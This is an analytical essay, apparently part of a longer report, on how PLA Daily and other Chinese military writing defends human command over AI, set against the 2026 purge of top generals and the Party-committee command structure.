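*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders* has the best evidence on how often PLA writers defend human command. Its author, Jaehwan Lim, teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan and is not the Yuhan Lim who wrote about commissars. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

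Lim searched the full text of each article for Chinese keywords and combinations of phrases that appeared close together. He counted an article as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility".

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
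| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Assertions as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Assertions of human authority therefore grew faster than writing on AI in general. If they had only kept pace with AI coverage since 2018, the newspaper would have printed about 117 of them in 2025, 36 fewer than it did. Lim concludes that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message.

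He is right about that, but the figures don't show that the newspaper has become much more insistent. Articles linking AI to command, where one would expect such a statement, roughly tripled over the same period, so growth of 3.4 times is only slightly faster. Most of the increase probably came from officers writing more about AI in command and repeating the usual formula at about the same rate as before.

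Lim did not classify the articles by hand, and he warns that his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways. One of his search phrases was "human-in-the-loop". In 2022 Yan Ke and his co-authors described that idea as a stage that armies would leave behind, but a search for the phrase might count their article as a defence of it. The count also can't distinguish a commander who approves each shot from one who approves a plan and lets the drones carry it out.

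Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's public position, not of what individual officers believe. He likewise doesn't treat the newspaper's silence on a problem as proof that officers haven't noticed it.

### Twenty to one

According to Lim, PLA Daily articles that defend human command usually do so in operational terms, referring to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command. These framings outnumber those based on the Party's leadership or political control by well over 20 to one. The usual argument concerns responsibility and would be familiar in any army.

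This is weaker evidence against Kania's hypothesis than it looks, because part of the ratio comes from the way Lim counted. An article that asserts the commander's authority has to mention a commander, so nearly all such articles will contain operational language, whatever the writer's motives. The ratio would be more informative alongside one for articles on other subjects. If PLA Daily's articles about tank maintenance also favour operational language by 20 to one, the ratio reflects how officers write about their work in general.

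Lim instead cautions that professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, so an argument in operational language can still have a political purpose. An officer who defends the commander's authority may be protecting his profession from algorithms or from politicians. Lim therefore treats the ratio as a measure of how officers argue for human command and draws no conclusion about their purpose.

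Lim argues against the idea that AI could replace weak officers. He finds that what the PLA's newspaper prints diverges from what the PLA is buying, which Bresnick and his colleagues studied. In his view, if AI is replacing commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an institution that has publicly rejected it for years.

The conflict is probably smaller than Lim suggests. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul were writing about systems that support decisions. An inexperienced general could let such a system analyse the situation, write the plan and recommend the attack, and then approve it himself. He would keep the final authority that PLA Daily demands, while the software made up for most of his inexperience.

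### The generals who disappeared

On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Liu's post was now vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

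AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that China removed both men from the state's military commission on 28 August. That left two active members out of seven, one of them Xi. On 21 September the Party's leaders expelled the two generals. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives the official findings that they had formed self-serving cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and taken huge bribes to help others get promoted. Military prosecutors were to take over the cases.

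In October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including both generals, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's other remaining member, to the Politburo. Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) still described him as the only general left on the commission. Zhang made his career in discipline inspection and, Lim notes, has never commanded troops in the field.

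Xi has begun to fill the ranks below them. In November, The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that new theatre commanders could be identified by their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing. But in August, Lim cited an estimate that permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the military's key posts.

The charges against the two generals concern loyalty and corruption, not their ability in war, so the purge fits Kania's picture of a Party afraid of losing its command better than it fits a Party worried about incompetence. But by removing experienced men, Xi made the army less competent, which gave him another reason to want machines that can help the remaining officers. Lim sees the purges and the push for AI as two parts of the problem of how Xi can control an army he does not fully trust to fight well.

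The removal of the two generals cannot have started the push for AI, because Xi's 2017 call for faster intelligentization and the procurement requests both came before it. An older distrust of officers might have, since Roderick Lee was already describing the leaders' doubts about them in January 2022. But armies with experienced generals are also buying AI to help with planning, so some of China's purchases can be explained without such doubts.

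### How fear could spoil the data

Lim argues that the purges could defeat the purpose of the machines. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report whatever pleases those above him. If he exaggerates his unit's readiness, the exaggeration enters the data that planning software uses and carries over into output that looks precise.

Suppose ten missile battalions each have 20 launchers, of which 13 work. Every commander is afraid to admit this and reports 18. A planning tool adds up the reports and gets a total of 180 working launchers, but only 130 can fire. It may produce a plan that would be excellent if the army had 50 more working launchers. A human planner who used the same reports would make the same mistake, unless he knew which commanders exaggerate.

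Lim thinks this weakness affects military AI tools that use readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records. It does not affect a system that recognises ships in satellite pictures, because fear of Xi does not change the pictures it learns from. But most of the software meant to make up for weak commanders depends on such reports and records, because it needs data on the state of its own army.

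The PLA knows that its units falsify reports. Lim cites disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. It also published 77 articles on the quality of AI's data in 2025, up from 9 in 2018. Lim searched for articles that connected the two subjects by naming officers' fear as a cause of bad military data, and found none.

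This gap may exist because officers haven't seen the connection, or because they see it but can't print it, since they would be blaming the chairman's own campaign. Lim says nobody can tell from open sources which is true. He argues that the gap does harm either way, since an army can't debate a problem in its newspaper or train against it if nobody may name it.

This argument is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of a spoiled system. PLA officers could still discuss the problem in classified reports, where discussion would be more useful. The army could also check reports against data that is harder to fake, such as fuel use or readings from sensors on the launchers. A leader who distrusts his officers has good reason to install such sensors. But someone has to maintain them, and a sufficiently frightened officer may find a way to make a broken launcher appear to work.

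### Four explanations and the texts

Chinese writers could insist on human command because of Party control, officers' professional interests, doubts about the technology or a wish to look responsible abroad. The texts should differ depending on the reason.

| Explanation | What the texts should contain | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party control | The Party's authority, or concern about *which* human decides | The 2018 Study Times article; "unauthorized actions" in the 2025 white paper | Most articles on human control leave the Party out |
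| Professional interest | A defence of commanders in particular | Appeals to a commander's creativity and experience | Some PLA writers expected AI to take over command |
| Technical caution | Limits that loosen as machines improve | Yan Ke's stages; worries about unreliable and opaque systems | Yuan Yi's permanent exception for strategy |
| Presentation abroad | Human control mostly in statements to foreigners | Jiang Bin and Meng Xiangqing in 2026 | 153 articles in PLA Daily in 2025 |

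The easiest explanation to test is that the insistence on human command is presentation for foreign audiences. This accounts well for Jiang's attack on American military AI and for Meng's speech in Singapore, but it can't account for the writing aimed at Chinese troops. The newspaper People's Navy printed Zhang Long's article on what AI cannot do as part of a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare. PLA Daily's editors know that foreigners read their paper, but a message for foreigners would hardly need 153 articles in Chinese in one year.

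China does not always present itself abroad as cautious, either. Kania noticed that a missile designer's promise of highly autonomous cruise missiles appeared in English, apparently for Western readers. A government that wants to deter its rivals has reason to publicize its weapons' autonomy, even while its diplomats emphasize restraint.

Technical caution explains much of the debate about individual weapons. Yan Ke's stages and Xiao Xingfu's case for redirecting drones are both based on what machines could not yet do, so these writers could later support giving machines more freedom without contradicting themselves.

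Yuan and his co-authors reserved strategy for humans however good AI becomes, and caution does not explain why. Party control could explain it, but so could any government's wish to decide for itself when to go to war.

Yuan's scheme also fits the explanation that officers were defending their profession. It transfers authority to machines mostly from gun crews and junior officers, while senior commanders keep most of theirs. The academics who proposed it did not command guns themselves, so they had no such authority to lose. But Li Minghai and others forecast in PLA Daily that machines would take over command, which suggests that quite a few officers were not defending their profession.

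If Party control explains the insistence on human command, it should matter which human decides. The other explanations do not predict this. An engineer worried about mistakes will accept any competent officer, but a Party worried about disobedience needs a loyal one with proper authorisation. Yuan's scheme, as Iida summarises it, requires only "humans", and a disloyal commander could confirm Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong's "key events" as easily as a loyal one.

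Newspaper articles may leave out the Party because every reader already knows whom a Chinese commander obeys. If so, no newspaper article could count against Party control as the explanation. Better evidence would come from any PLA rules on who can arm and launch an autonomous weapon, and whether a commissar has to agree.

Of the arguments for human command, the one from responsibility could most easily conceal a concern for Party control. In the PLA, the person responsible for a decision ultimately answers to the Party, which can expel him and hand his case to prosecutors, as it did with Zhang Youxia. It cannot do this to an algorithm. But the United States also wants an officer it can court-martial, so the argument would exist without the Party, even if the Party has an additional reason to favor it.

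The texts suggest that the insistence on human command comes more from technical caution and concern about responsibility than from fear for the Party's command. Kania's hypothesis may still be right about the top few leaders, who seldom give their reasons in PLA Daily.

### Whether a committee can keep up

If Party control matters, it may matter most because it causes delay. The Party committee that decides a unit's major issues needs time to meet and agree, and its work covers far more than combat. Yuhan Lim lists military affairs, political work, the readiness of personnel and logistics. According to The Washington Times (2025), Larry Wortzel, a retired American officer and former military attaché in China, has argued that commissars who share power with commanders already hamper the PLA, and that AI weapons will make this worse. CEPA, an American research institute, also thinks centralised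 decision-making may keep the PLA from using decision-support AI well.

The alternative is mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. RAND (2026) considered several futures for the PLA. In one, the Party puts political control first and keeps command centralised, which makes decisions slower, less flexible and worse. RAND thinks sharing command between two officers would leave weaknesses even if Beijing fully adopted mission command.

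Chinese supporters of mission command could answer this by arguing for "decentralized execution while retaining high levels of Party control when it matters," the analyst Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Military Times (2025).

An autonomous weapon could suit this compromise rather well. A committee that sets limits for a destroyer has to trust the captain to respect them, but it can have a drone's limits written into its software. The drone has no personal motive to exceed them. If it works as designed, a Party that distrusts its junior officers could let it act alone more readily than it would let them.

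The difficulty comes when the limits need changing. Suppose a committee takes thirty minutes to meet, agree on new limits for a swarm and send them out. If the battle requires new limits every two hours, the drones spend a quarter of their time under outdated ones. If it requires them every forty minutes, that share rises to three-quarters, and if every twenty minutes, each new set is out of date before it arrives.

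The committee can respond by setting wider limits, which gives the machines more authority. It can also let the commander or the commissar change the limits alone and report afterwards, as the emergency rule already allows. Or it can use software to draft the new limits and approve them in a minute or two, with hardly any deliberation. Each option saves time by taking some of the decision away from the committee.

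This would weaken collective leadership, but not necessarily Xi. Senior leaders can already bypass intermediate headquarters and direct a unit themselves, and Military Times reports that they may do so more often if Beijing keeps its tight system. AI that sums up a battle for Xi would make such orders easier to give. He also seems willing to do without a full committee at the top. Jaehwan Lim argues that a two-member commission cannot function as a Party committee, and that Xi either accepts the damage to secure loyalty or sees the commission as increasingly ceremonial.

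Kania's phrase "absolute command" therefore covers two arrangements that AI could affect in opposite ways. A committee of five to nine people who must agree would find it hard to command a swarm that needs new orders every few minutes, but a chairman who can give the orders himself would find it much easier.
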